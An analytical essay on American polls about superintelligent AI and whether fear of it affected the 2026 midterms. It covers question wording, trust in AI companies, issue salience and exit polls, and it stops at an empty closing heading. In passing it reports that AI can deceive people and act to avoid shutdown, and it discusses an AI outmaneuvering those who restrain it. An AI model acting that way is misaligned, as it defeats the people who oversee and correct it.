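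If voters in the Bryson Gillette survey were thinking of unregulated development, the 58% could likewise include many who would prefer strict rules to a ban.

Support for federal oversight was steadier. The institute asked about oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Choice or proposal | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
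| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

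What voters read helps explain the range. The proposal that got 59% support came with critics' warnings that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI. In the choice where 78% favored standards, the alternative was to have no new rules for AI companies and place all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The institute says its central questions presented the counterargument alongside regulation, but neither option in that choice mentioned a downside of regulating, such as slower innovation. The 78% is therefore probably close to the most support that oversight can get, and the 59% is a better guide to how much it would have in a real debate.

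The institute also tested a statement very close to Bryson Gillette's question. It found that 82% agreed that AI companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control it, while 8% disagreed and 10% were unsure. The 24-point gap between this result and the 58% finding does not measure how many voters object only until companies show control. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, particularly when nobody presents the other side, and voters who want a permanent ban could agree with this one too. Still, the high agreement makes it likely that proof of control matters to many people who would not oppose the technology outright.

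Two other polls suggest that mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 57% wanted more government oversight even if it slowed AI progress. Quinnipiac also mentioned slower development, yet 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards. Support may have been higher there because "independent" is a more popular word than "government".

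### How one public could give four different results

The figures of 30%, 58%, 64% and 68% could all come from a single group of people with fixed opinions. Suppose 100 voters divide as follows, and each answers every question honestly.

| Voters | Opinion | Never build it | Oppose companies building it | Never, or not until safe | Support the pause and ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Nobody should ever build it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
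| 22 | Companies should not be building it now, because nobody has proved it safe | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 | Companies are the right builders, once there is proof of safety | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | A public laboratory should build it now, and companies should not | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | Companies should build it slowly under a strict regulator | no | no | no | yes |
| 26 | Companies should build it under ordinary rules or none | no | no | no | no |
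| **100** | **Number answering yes** | **30** | **58** | **64** | **68** |

The 12 voters who trust companies but want proof first don't object to companies as such, so they don't say "oppose" when a question leaves out safety. They support the bill because it would stop anyone from building an unproven system, and they assume Congress could lift the ban later. The 6 who favor a public laboratory oppose companies building superintelligent AI but reject the bill, since it would stop their laboratory too. The 4 who want a strict regulator accept the ban in order to get one.

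These group sizes are invented, and many others would produce the same totals. For example, the group that favors a public laboratory could be empty if a few more of those waiting for proof had said "oppose". But however the voters divide, if 30% would never accept superintelligent AI and 58% oppose companies building it, at least 28 of every 58 opponents, or nearly half, would accept it under some condition or from some other builder. This assumes the 30% figure from 2025 was still about right for registered voters in late 2026. After a month of public warnings from AI researchers, the true share may have been higher.

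### Why 64% and 58% do not show a decline

Opposition was 64% in the first Bryson Gillette survey and 58% in the second, a year later. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a 6-point gap, so the difference can look like a real change.

In the example above, the same gap appears although nobody changes their mind. The 64% from 2025 includes everyone who wanted proof of safety first, because the survey offered that as a position. The 2026 question, as reported, did not, so people who wanted proof had to decide for themselves whether that counted as opposition. The 58% is therefore not comparable with the 64%, or with the 30% who said "never" in 2025. The second comparison would suggest that opposition had almost doubled.

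The surveys also covered different groups of people and described the technology differently. Each difference could have moved the result by a few points, in a direction that is hard to guess.

Pollsters who repeated a question give a better idea of the trend, and they found no decline in concern. Quinnipiac reported that 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a larger change, with the share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI rising from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. None of these questions was about superintelligent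 AI, so opposition to building it could have changed differently. To measure that, Bryson Gillette would have to repeat one of its own questions, word for word, with the same kind of sample.

### Whether respondents had settled views

Many respondents may never have thought about superintelligent AI before seeing the question, and people often answer survey questions on subjects they have never considered. On this view, the 58% measures a first reaction to an alarming phrase, and the results change so much with the wording because respondents have no settled opinion.

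How much this matters depends on how people without a view choose their answers. Suppose 30% of respondents had no view and everyone had to say "support" or "oppose". If those without a view answered at random, half would have said "oppose", contributing 15 of the 58 points. The other 43 points would have come from the 70% with a view, about 61% of whom would have been opposed, so random answers would have made the majority look slightly smaller than it was. But if everyone without a view said "oppose" because caution seemed sensible, they would have contributed 30 points. The other 28 points would mean that only 40% of people with a view were opposed.

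The objection is therefore serious only if unprepared respondents lean toward caution, and the evidence on that is mixed. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey tested people's knowledge of current AI with 16 questions. Among those with low scores, 49% said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should be developed only once it was safe, compared with 72% of those with high scores. If opposition were mostly a reflex among people who knew little about AI, low scorers should have given those answers more often than high scorers.

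However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes those things is likely to score higher and to worry more, so the test partly measured worry. The result was the opposite when people rated their own knowledge. Those who wanted superhuman AI stopped or held back were more likely than other adults to say they knew little or nothing about AI. Of this group, 27% had never used AI tools.

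Supporters of AI regulation can reply that majorities favor caution regardless of who runs the poll or how the question is worded. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that presented registered voters with the competing argument directly. In that poll, 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fox News, a conservative network, and Rutgers, a public university, have no obvious shared reason to exaggerate support for caution.

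Majorities also appear in both parties, although the size of the gap between them depends on the question.

| Opinion | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they show control | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% |
| Guardrails are better than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 77% |
| Support the bill with a pause and a ban | Data for Progress | 72% | 63% |
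| A temporary ban is better than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 73% | 56% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July | 80% | 58% |

Republicans and Democrats agree almost completely that control should come first, but they differ by more than 20 points on pace and on the government's record on regulation. Republicans may be reluctant to criticize a Republican administration, which would explain the gap on regulation better than the gap on pace. Only 49% of Republicans favored sharing safety standards with other countries when the AI Policy Institute's question included the argument that China would carry on without restrictions.

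The answers in the table show that Americans lean toward caution, and random answers could not produce that result so consistently. They don't show that Americans have settled on a policy, because a voter with only a vague feeling that someone should be careful with AI could give the cautious answer to every question. Support for stopping AI development is much less consistent. It was 21% when guardrails were the alternative, 30% when slowing down was an option, and 68% when the choice was to support or oppose a bill.

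## Fear of losing control and distrust of AI companies

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61% of voters expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and 58% opposed companies building it. Fear of losing control may explain some of this opposition, but distrust of AI companies may also contribute. Mousicos describes a trust gap between these companies and the public, and cites an expert's view that businesses have a "trust deficit", perhaps because people expect AI to eliminate jobs. Better engineering might reduce fear of the technology but would do little to reduce distrust of the companies.

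The 61% can be interpreted in more than one way. "Humans" could mean anyone, including the AI's own engineers, or people in general, so a voter who expected a few executives to command the AI while everyone else lived with the results could have answered either way. The question, as reported, was about what would happen rather than what is possible, so the 61% may include voters who think control is achievable but expect companies to neglect it. Having "little" control could still include being able to switch off an AI that people could not steer. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

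### Three beliefs that lead to opposition

Some voters may believe that nobody could control superintelligent AI. They can argue from the survey's definition that an AI better than people at strategy and persuasion could outmaneuver anyone trying to restrain it. The argument also assumes that the AI would pursue goals that conflict with human ones, that nobody will find a reliable way to prevent this before companies build it, and that the harm from losing control would outweigh the benefits. If all of this is right, a government laboratory would be as dangerous as a company. The assumption about goals is the easiest to dispute, because the definition did not specify whether the AI would act on its own.

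Other voters may think superintelligent AI can be controlled but expect AI companies to do it badly. Safety work takes time and money, and a company that pauses to do it can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. This argument holds only if nobody outside the companies forces them all to do safety work, and Mousicos notes that Congress had passed no federal AI law when the survey came out. A voter who reasons this way has reason to oppose companies building superintelligent AI under current rules, but a strict regulator could remove the objection.

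The third belief is that companies would control the AI and use it for their own benefit. A company that owns an AI better than everyone at research, strategy and persuasion would gain enormous economic and political power. If its leaders would use that power for themselves, and if customers, courts and elections could not take it back, the public has reason to stop the company from getting it. Proof that the AI was controllable would not reassure voters who hold this belief, and might worry them more, because a company could use the AI to dominate others only if the AI followed its orders.

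Fear of unemployment best fits the belief about self-interest, since even an obedient AI can replace workers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 79% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

People can hold several of these beliefs at once. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 66% of adults said the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same of concentrated power, so at least 31% said both.

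Some voters may oppose superintelligent AI for reasons other than fear of losing control or distrust of AI companies. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans and concludes that they do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. A voter could expect the AI to be safe and the companies to be honest, and still not want to live in the world those companies plan to build.

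### How far the two answers overlap

Mousicos reports that 58% of respondents opposed building superintelligent AI and that 61% expected little or no control over it, but doesn't report how many gave both answers. That share must be at least 19%, because the two figures add up to 119%, and it can't exceed 58%.

| Case | Both answers | Opposed only | Expected little or no control only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
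| Smallest possible overlap | 19% | 39% | 42% | 0% |
| Answers unrelated | 35% | 23% | 26% | 16% |
| Largest possible overlap | 58% | 0% | 3% | 39% |

So somewhere between a third of the opponents and all of them expected little or no control. The middle row shows that 35% of voters would have given both answers if views on control were unrelated to opposition. An overlap of that size would therefore be no evidence that voters oppose superintelligent AI because they fear losing control.

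Bryson Gillette could test whether fear of losing control explains the opposition by publishing the share opposed among voters who expected little or no control and among everyone else. For example, if 80% of the first group and 24% of the second were opposed, the total would still be 58%, and fear of losing control would be a strong candidate for the main reason. It would be a poor candidate if both groups were equally opposed, at 58%. Even a strong link would not prove that the fear came first, because voters who already dislike AI companies may agree with any gloomy forecast about their products.

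An experiment would be better evidence, because its results would differ depending on which of the three beliefs voters hold. The firm could randomly split 1,000 voters into four groups and ask each group about a different version of the project, varying who builds the AI and whether independent scientists have proved that people can control it.

| Main reason for opposition | Company, no proof | Company, with proof | Public laboratory, no proof | Public laboratory, with proof |
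|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could control it | high | low | high | low |
| Companies would control it badly | high | low | low | low |
| Companies would control it for their own benefit | high | high | low | low |

The predictions for a public laboratory hold only if voters trust it more than a company, and many may not. Some voters would also refuse to believe any proof. With 250 people in each group, the difference between two groups would have to exceed about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance.

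Pollsters can also ask people for their reasons. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 US adults answering open-ended questions aloud in March and April 2026, then transcribed and sorted the answers. This method can turn up reasons that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. But people do not always know why they hold an opinion, and may repeat whatever they heard last.

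### How afraid people are, and of what

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of US adults from September 30, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Given that wording, someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so the 38% is a better measure of strong fear.

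Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse worried 52% more, and autonomous agents 33%, which suggests that AI escaping control is not the public's main fear. If the adults Quinnipiac surveyed resembled the voters Bryson Gillette surveyed, at least 28% expected little or no control over superintelligent AI but did not rank autonomous agents as the greater danger. Many of them may see misuse as a present danger and loss of control as a later one.

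The 52% should not all count as distrust of AI companies, because Quinnipiac's question did not single them out. Respondents worried about people misusing AI could have been thinking of criminals, foreign armies or their own government.

Party differences do not help to separate fear from distrust. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Republicans are also the most trusting of businesses that use AI, according to Gallup. Either their lower concern or their greater trust could explain why they are less inclined to stop development.

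### How far people trust the companies

Trust in the leaders of AI companies is very low. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 3% of adults had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had little and 45% had none. Since 74% had little or no trust and 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have felt both ways. Asking whether fear or distrust is the real reason may therefore make nearly half the public choose between two views they hold.

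Other polls asked more specific questions about trust. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of US adults in a November Pew Research Center survey had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026), an opinion article for Time, similarly claims that most voters do not trust AI company leaders to decide in "society's best interests", but the sample and pollster behind that claim are unconfirmed. Both wordings are about whose interests the leaders serve, so they come closest to the belief that companies would control AI for their own benefit.

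Gallup instead asked adults how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 27% answered "a lot" or "some". "Responsibly" covers both competence and motives. The question also covers every business that uses AI, including banks and hospitals, few of which will ever build a superintelligent system. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a November 13 question about major AI companies, is worded even more broadly. A person could rate the leaders untrustworthy because they seem greedy, reckless or just unfamiliar.

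Much of this distrust is part of a broader distrust of institutions. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans had net positive trust only in themselves, their families and their friends, and net distrust of every other entity tested, from news organizations to AI companies. A voter who distrusts all large institutions would have little reason to prefer a government laboratory to a company, so general distrust may lead people to want nobody to build superintelligent AI.

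GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, also found only low to middling trust in technology companies or governments to manage AI well. Gallup's 27% was down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that distrust is the main cause of opposition. Adults under 30 are less trusting than the public as a whole, but in the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, the people who wanted superhuman AI stopped or held back were older than average, and those content with current development were younger. Young people may have changed their minds since then. Gallup found that the share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. I would not treat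 this as strong evidence either way without age breakdowns from the 2026 survey.

### Whether the fear comes from ignorance

People who build AI sometimes suspect that the public fears it for lack of understanding. On this view, someone who has seen films about killer robots but never used a chatbot imagines the worst, and using one would calm them. If so, people who know more about AI should be less afraid of losing control of it.

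In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 77% of adults with high scores on its knowledge test said loss of control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those with low scores. About 24% of adults scored high (12 or more out of 16) and 15% scored low (7 or fewer). These groups had roughly 480 and 300 people, so the 25-point gap is well above the 7 points that chance would rarely exceed, or 8 with a design effect of 1.5.

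The gap may exist because low scorers were less willing to call anything a good reason. They also rated most of the benefits lower. Averaging the survey's six risks and six benefits of superhuman AI shows how much of the gap this reluctance explains.

| Share calling it a good reason | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to develop: AI becomes impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
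| Not to develop: power concentrated in its creators | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Not to develop: possible human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Not to develop: average of all six risks | 74.5% | 64.2% | 49.8% |
| To develop: average of all six benefits | 61.8% | 60.5% | 53.8% |

High scorers rated the risks almost 13 points above the benefits, while low scorers rated the risks 4 points below the benefits. A general reluctance to agree therefore explains only part of the difference.

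A larger problem is that the test partly measured worry about AI, though only in two of its 16 questions, on deception and avoiding shutdown. A person could miss both and still score 12. Age may matter too, since nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, while over a third of the low scorers were under 35. The result doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people afraid of it, but it is strong evidence against the idea that mainly people who know little about AI fear it.

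The same survey gives a different picture when respondents are grouped by experience instead of test scores. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, and 39% among daily users. It was highest, at 52%, among people who worked in AI, whose views may reflect their career interests as well as their knowledge. Respondents could support more than one approach, and these groups generally supported regulation too. Self-described experts gave the most support to regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, and daily users to regulating it like software.

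Calling yourself an expert was clearly different from scoring well on the test. Among self-described experts, 36% thought that something would prevent the development of superhuman AI, much closer to the 31% of low scorers who thought so than to the 15% of high scorers. Low scorers were as open to unrestricted development as daily users, both at 39%.

Daily AI users do seem to trust the companies more. Just Capital (2026), an organization that studies what the public expects of large companies, surveyed 1,000 US adults on August 18. Among daily users, 29% wanted an industry coalition to oversee AI, compared with 18% of all adults. Yet frequent users were more likely than others to support a pause in AI development. Support was 78% among those who used AI a few times a week and similar among daily users. People who used AI less were more often unsure about a pause, but no more likely to oppose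 one. So trusting the companies more does not seem to stop people from wanting a pause.

People who already trust AI are more likely to use it every day, so higher trust among daily users does not show that use creates trust. If use created trust, trust should have risen as AI spread, and it has not. YouGov polled 1,287 US adults in December 2025 and concluded that greater exposure had not led to greater trust. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that use was increasing while opinions of AI worsened. Gallup found that the share of adults who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over the past year.

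### Whether the fear comes from the news

Alarming news, some of it from the AI industry, may also contribute to the fear. *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that hype about AI's danger has damaged trust in the field, and that much of that hype came from leading AI companies trying to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful. The September warnings from Anthropic's chief executive and a departing researcher could have damaged voters' trust just before the Bryson Gillette survey.

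Polls from that autumn give this explanation little support. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans had a favorable view of AI in early October, up from 42% a month earlier, and 45% had an unfavorable view, down from 51%. Chance could explain much of that change, but a month of frightening headlines should have moved opinion the other way. Navigator's question is only an indirect test, though, because a person can like AI products and still fear superintelligent AI.

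In the 2025 survey, a year before the September warnings, two-thirds of adults already saw loss of control as a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Earlier coverage could still have shaped that view, but it may have taught people about AI as well as frightening them, and a fear that began with an accurate news report is not a sign of ignorance. High scorers most often got their information about AI from science communicators and traditional news media, where they could have learned that AI systems sometimes deceive people.

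## Whether the opinion was strong enough to move votes

Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could "steer the midterms in a certain direction" and influence which party would control Congress. But an opinion can be popular without affecting an election. Most Americans tell pollsters they would like to stop changing the clocks twice a year, and hardly anyone chooses a senator on that basis. For fear of superintelligent AI to have steered the midterms, five things had to be true:

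- Many voters opposed the technology or feared it.
- They ranked the issue high enough to act on it.
- The candidates on their ballots differed on it.
- They knew that the candidates differed.
- Enough of them switched candidates, or voted when they would otherwise have stayed home, to change results.

The Bryson Gillette survey, as reported, is decent evidence that a majority of voters held the opinion, at least when asked, but it doesn't show whether the opinion affected their votes. Respondents considered superintelligent AI without weighing it against concerns such as rent or health insurance, and the reported results don't cover candidates or voting plans. However common the fear was, it could have changed votes only if all five conditions held at least partly.

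### How high voters ranked AI

Salience is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. Pollsters measure it by having people choose among issues, for example by asking which two matter most to them.

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Both rates are approximate because of rounding, but even at the highest rate rounding allows, about nine in ten voters who thought extinction likely ranked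 other issues higher.

Voters who think extinction is likely can consistently vote on other issues, even though extinction would make those issues irrelevant. The question, as reported, gave no time frame, and someone who expects extinction in two centuries can sensibly vote based on this year's hospital bills. Voters may also think extinction is likely but that no member of Congress will prevent it.

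Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, and compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally, would be unpopular, but people learned how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 only after the Supreme Court did it. If AI follows the same pattern, a serious accident could make it a leading issue within weeks, and earlier polls would give little warning.

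Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, gave people a much longer list of issues, and they ranked AI 29th of 39. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI had risen more than any other issue over the past year and had passed guns, climate change and abortion. Despite AI's low ranking, 69% of Americans in the same survey thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful", a larger majority than Bryson Gillette's 58%.

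The 69% figure appears in a hostile review by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the survey "a Democratic Party messaging document" and points out that the last slide of the survey report gives the purpose as finding rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". Blue Rose made respondents choose between helping workers who lose jobs to AI and helping technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. It also showed them an advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. Blue Rose gave the 69% far more prominence than the nearly even split between people who were optimistic about AI's future (44%) and those who were pessimistic (41%).

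Most of these criticisms are fair and are a good reason to discount the survey's policy results, but they matter less for the ranking. A defender of Blue Rose could reply that a firm trying to exaggerate AI's importance would be unlikely to publish a ranking that put it 29th, and that campaigns need to know what voters really care about when they choose what to advertise. The claim that AI rose faster than any other issue deserves more doubt, because it suits the firm's message and an issue that starts near the bottom has the most room to climb.

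The Argument ran its poll three months before the warnings of September 2026, which could have made AI a higher priority for voters. In Navigator Research's survey of October 1 to 5, 83% of Americans said they were hearing news about AI. Even so, only 3% of voters in an NBC News poll that month chose AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. That question could have missed voters who worried about AI for other reasons. Gallup's monthly poll would include them, because it asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The share who named the advancement of computers or technology was 1% in both August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, but the September poll began on the first of the month, too early to register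 most of the warnings.

AI also had to compete with other major issues that autumn. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and its importance reached a new high in early October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup's polling just before the election.

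Senior congressional staff had expected something similar. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them listed inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, and 6% listed AI and data centers. Democratic and Republican staff gave similar answers on both issues.

### Whether voters saw a difference between the parties

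Even voters who care about AI more than any other issue can base their vote on it only if they prefer one candidate's position to another's. Most people did not see either party as better on AI.

In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party more, Labow reports. The 2-point gap is smaller than the poll's margin of sampling error of ±2.9 points. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found an equally close result in early March, according to The Washington Times (2026). But Navigator Research found a 9-point Democratic advantage in early October.

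| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Democrats better | Republicans better | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February 27 to March 3 | 19% | 20% | 33% both inadequate, 24% little difference |
| AP-NORC | September 24 to 28 | 23% | 21% | 39% neither |
| Navigator Research | October 1 to 5 | 32% | 23% | 44% neither or unsure |

The question's wording may partly explain the larger gap in the last row. Navigator Research asked people to choose between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans", and 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The more useful result is that 44% had no preference on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

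These questions are an imperfect test because they measure which party people trust, not whether people think the parties disagree. A voter could know that Sanders wants superintelligent AI banned and that Trump opposes strict regulation, and still trust neither party to handle it well. Voters also choose between candidates, and a Democrat may be friendlier to AI companies than the Republican on the same ballot. But many voters know little about their House candidates beyond the party label. If they can't infer a candidate's position on AI from that label, most of them will never find out that the candidates differ.

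Few people probably knew what their House candidates thought about superintelligent AI, since few seem to have followed the September debate closely. Navigator Research found that 59% had heard little or nothing about Trump's order officially renaming AI "Super Intelligence". 83% of Americans did not know who Dario Amodei was, only weeks after he had called for a slowdown.

The candidates may also have had little reason to disagree. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. When voters in both parties want the same thing, both candidates can promise it, so the issue may matter a great deal to voters without giving them a reason to change their vote.

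### How many votes could have moved

Some assumed numbers show how large an effect to expect. Suppose 6% of voters rank AI highly, as in The Argument's poll. Suppose a quarter of those voters face candidates who visibly differ on it, and a fifth of that group would switch candidates because of it. The share of votes that moves is

0.06 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

Only the 6% comes from a poll. The quarter and the fifth are guesses.

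In a House race with 300,000 votes, 0.3% is 900 people. Each of them moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the margin changes by 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. If the 900 were people who would otherwise have stayed home, the margin would change by only about 0.3 points. On these numbers, AI would decide a seat only in a near tie.

This assumes the effect is spread evenly across the country, which it probably would not be. If the candidates visibly differ on AI in only a quarter of the races, every voter in those races who ranks AI highly has a real choice. Then 6% × 20% = 1.2% of voters switch in each of those races, which changes the margin by 2.4 points, and nobody switches elsewhere. The national total is still 0.3%, but a seat won by 2 points could now change hands. A 2.4-point change would not have been enough in Ohio's Senate race, which the Democrat won by about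 five points according to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). To close a five-point gap, 2.5% of voters would have to switch, which is more than two-fifths of those who rank AI highly.

The formula multiplies its terms, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The assumption with the widest plausible range therefore matters most.

| Assumption | Starting value | Plausible range | Votes moved |
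|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rank AI highly | 6% | 1% to 25% | 0.05% to 1.25% |
| Share of those facing candidates who visibly differ | 25% | 10% to 50% | 0.12% to 0.6% |
| Share of those who would switch | 20% | 5% to 40% | 0.075% to 0.6% |

Salience has by far the widest range, from Gallup's 1% to roughly the share of voters who called AI data centers "crucial" in the Associated Press's election survey. The high value applies only if a vote against data centers counts as a vote about AI.

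The formula also holds only if every switcher moves toward the same party. If 60% moved to the Democrats and 40% to the Republicans, most of the switches would cancel out and the net shift would be a fifth as large, or 0.06% of votes. That split is realistic because it is close to the ratio in Navigator Research's survey, where 32% trusted the Democrats and 23% trusted the Republicans.

### What voters reported on November 3

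Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Exit polls and post-election surveys from NBC News, CBS News, the Associated Press and Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, measured views on AI in general or on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies rely on. None is known to have measured views on superintelligent AI, so the results provide only indirect evidence about Tech.co's suggestion.

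The figures also appear to contradict one another. Lundry, who built a website that tracked local votes on data centers, reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, said in a Newsweek panel discussion a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

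The results make more sense in order of how much freedom the question gave people to call AI important.

| Poll | Subject | What respondents did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | advancement of computers or technology | named the country's most important problem in their own words | 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI | chose what drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers | chose the country's most important issue | 3% |
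| TrueDot, October 29 | data centers | chose the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| The Argument, May to June | AI | chose their two top issues | 6% |
| Associated Press, election survey | AI data centers | rated them "crucial" | about 25% |
| NBC News, exit poll | AI and data centers | rated them a crucial or major factor | 56% |

People who rate issues one at a time can call all of them important, and many do. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. The 56% who said the same of AI and data centers is low by comparison. The share who called AI and data centers crucial was 23%, close to the Associated Press result.

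An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot, which Lundry also describes, shows how much the question format matters. TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of everyone in that second half, 33% reported an influence. The gap was 24 points, while chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between groups of this size.

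OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an obvious interest in a low number. That is a reason for caution about the 3% share who named data centers as their top issue, although NBC's poll that month found the same share. The funding matters less for the experiment, which shows only that people readily give an issue some weight when the question assumes it deserves some.

### Whether a vote against data centers was a vote about AI

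Most voters' main worry about data centers was something other than AI itself. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% AI harms, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In August, University of Massachusetts researchers asked opponents of data centers to explain their opposition in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that the most common concerns were environmental damage, at 28%, and quality of life, at 15%.

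If 33% of voters let data centers influence their vote, and 15% of those worried mainly about AI harms, then roughly 5% of voters were influenced by data centers mainly because of what AI might do. That 5% includes people thinking of lost jobs or fake videos, so the share thinking of superintelligent AI, which nobody has measured, must be smaller.

Some of the opposition may still have expressed a wider unease. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek panel that voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was moving faster and was less and less in their control. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them. According to Mills, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School thought that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings.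 A voter with that feeling might well have told Bryson Gillette that humans would keep little control over superintelligent AI. But these impressions from campaign work and focus groups cannot show how many votes the feeling changed.

### How analysts explained the result

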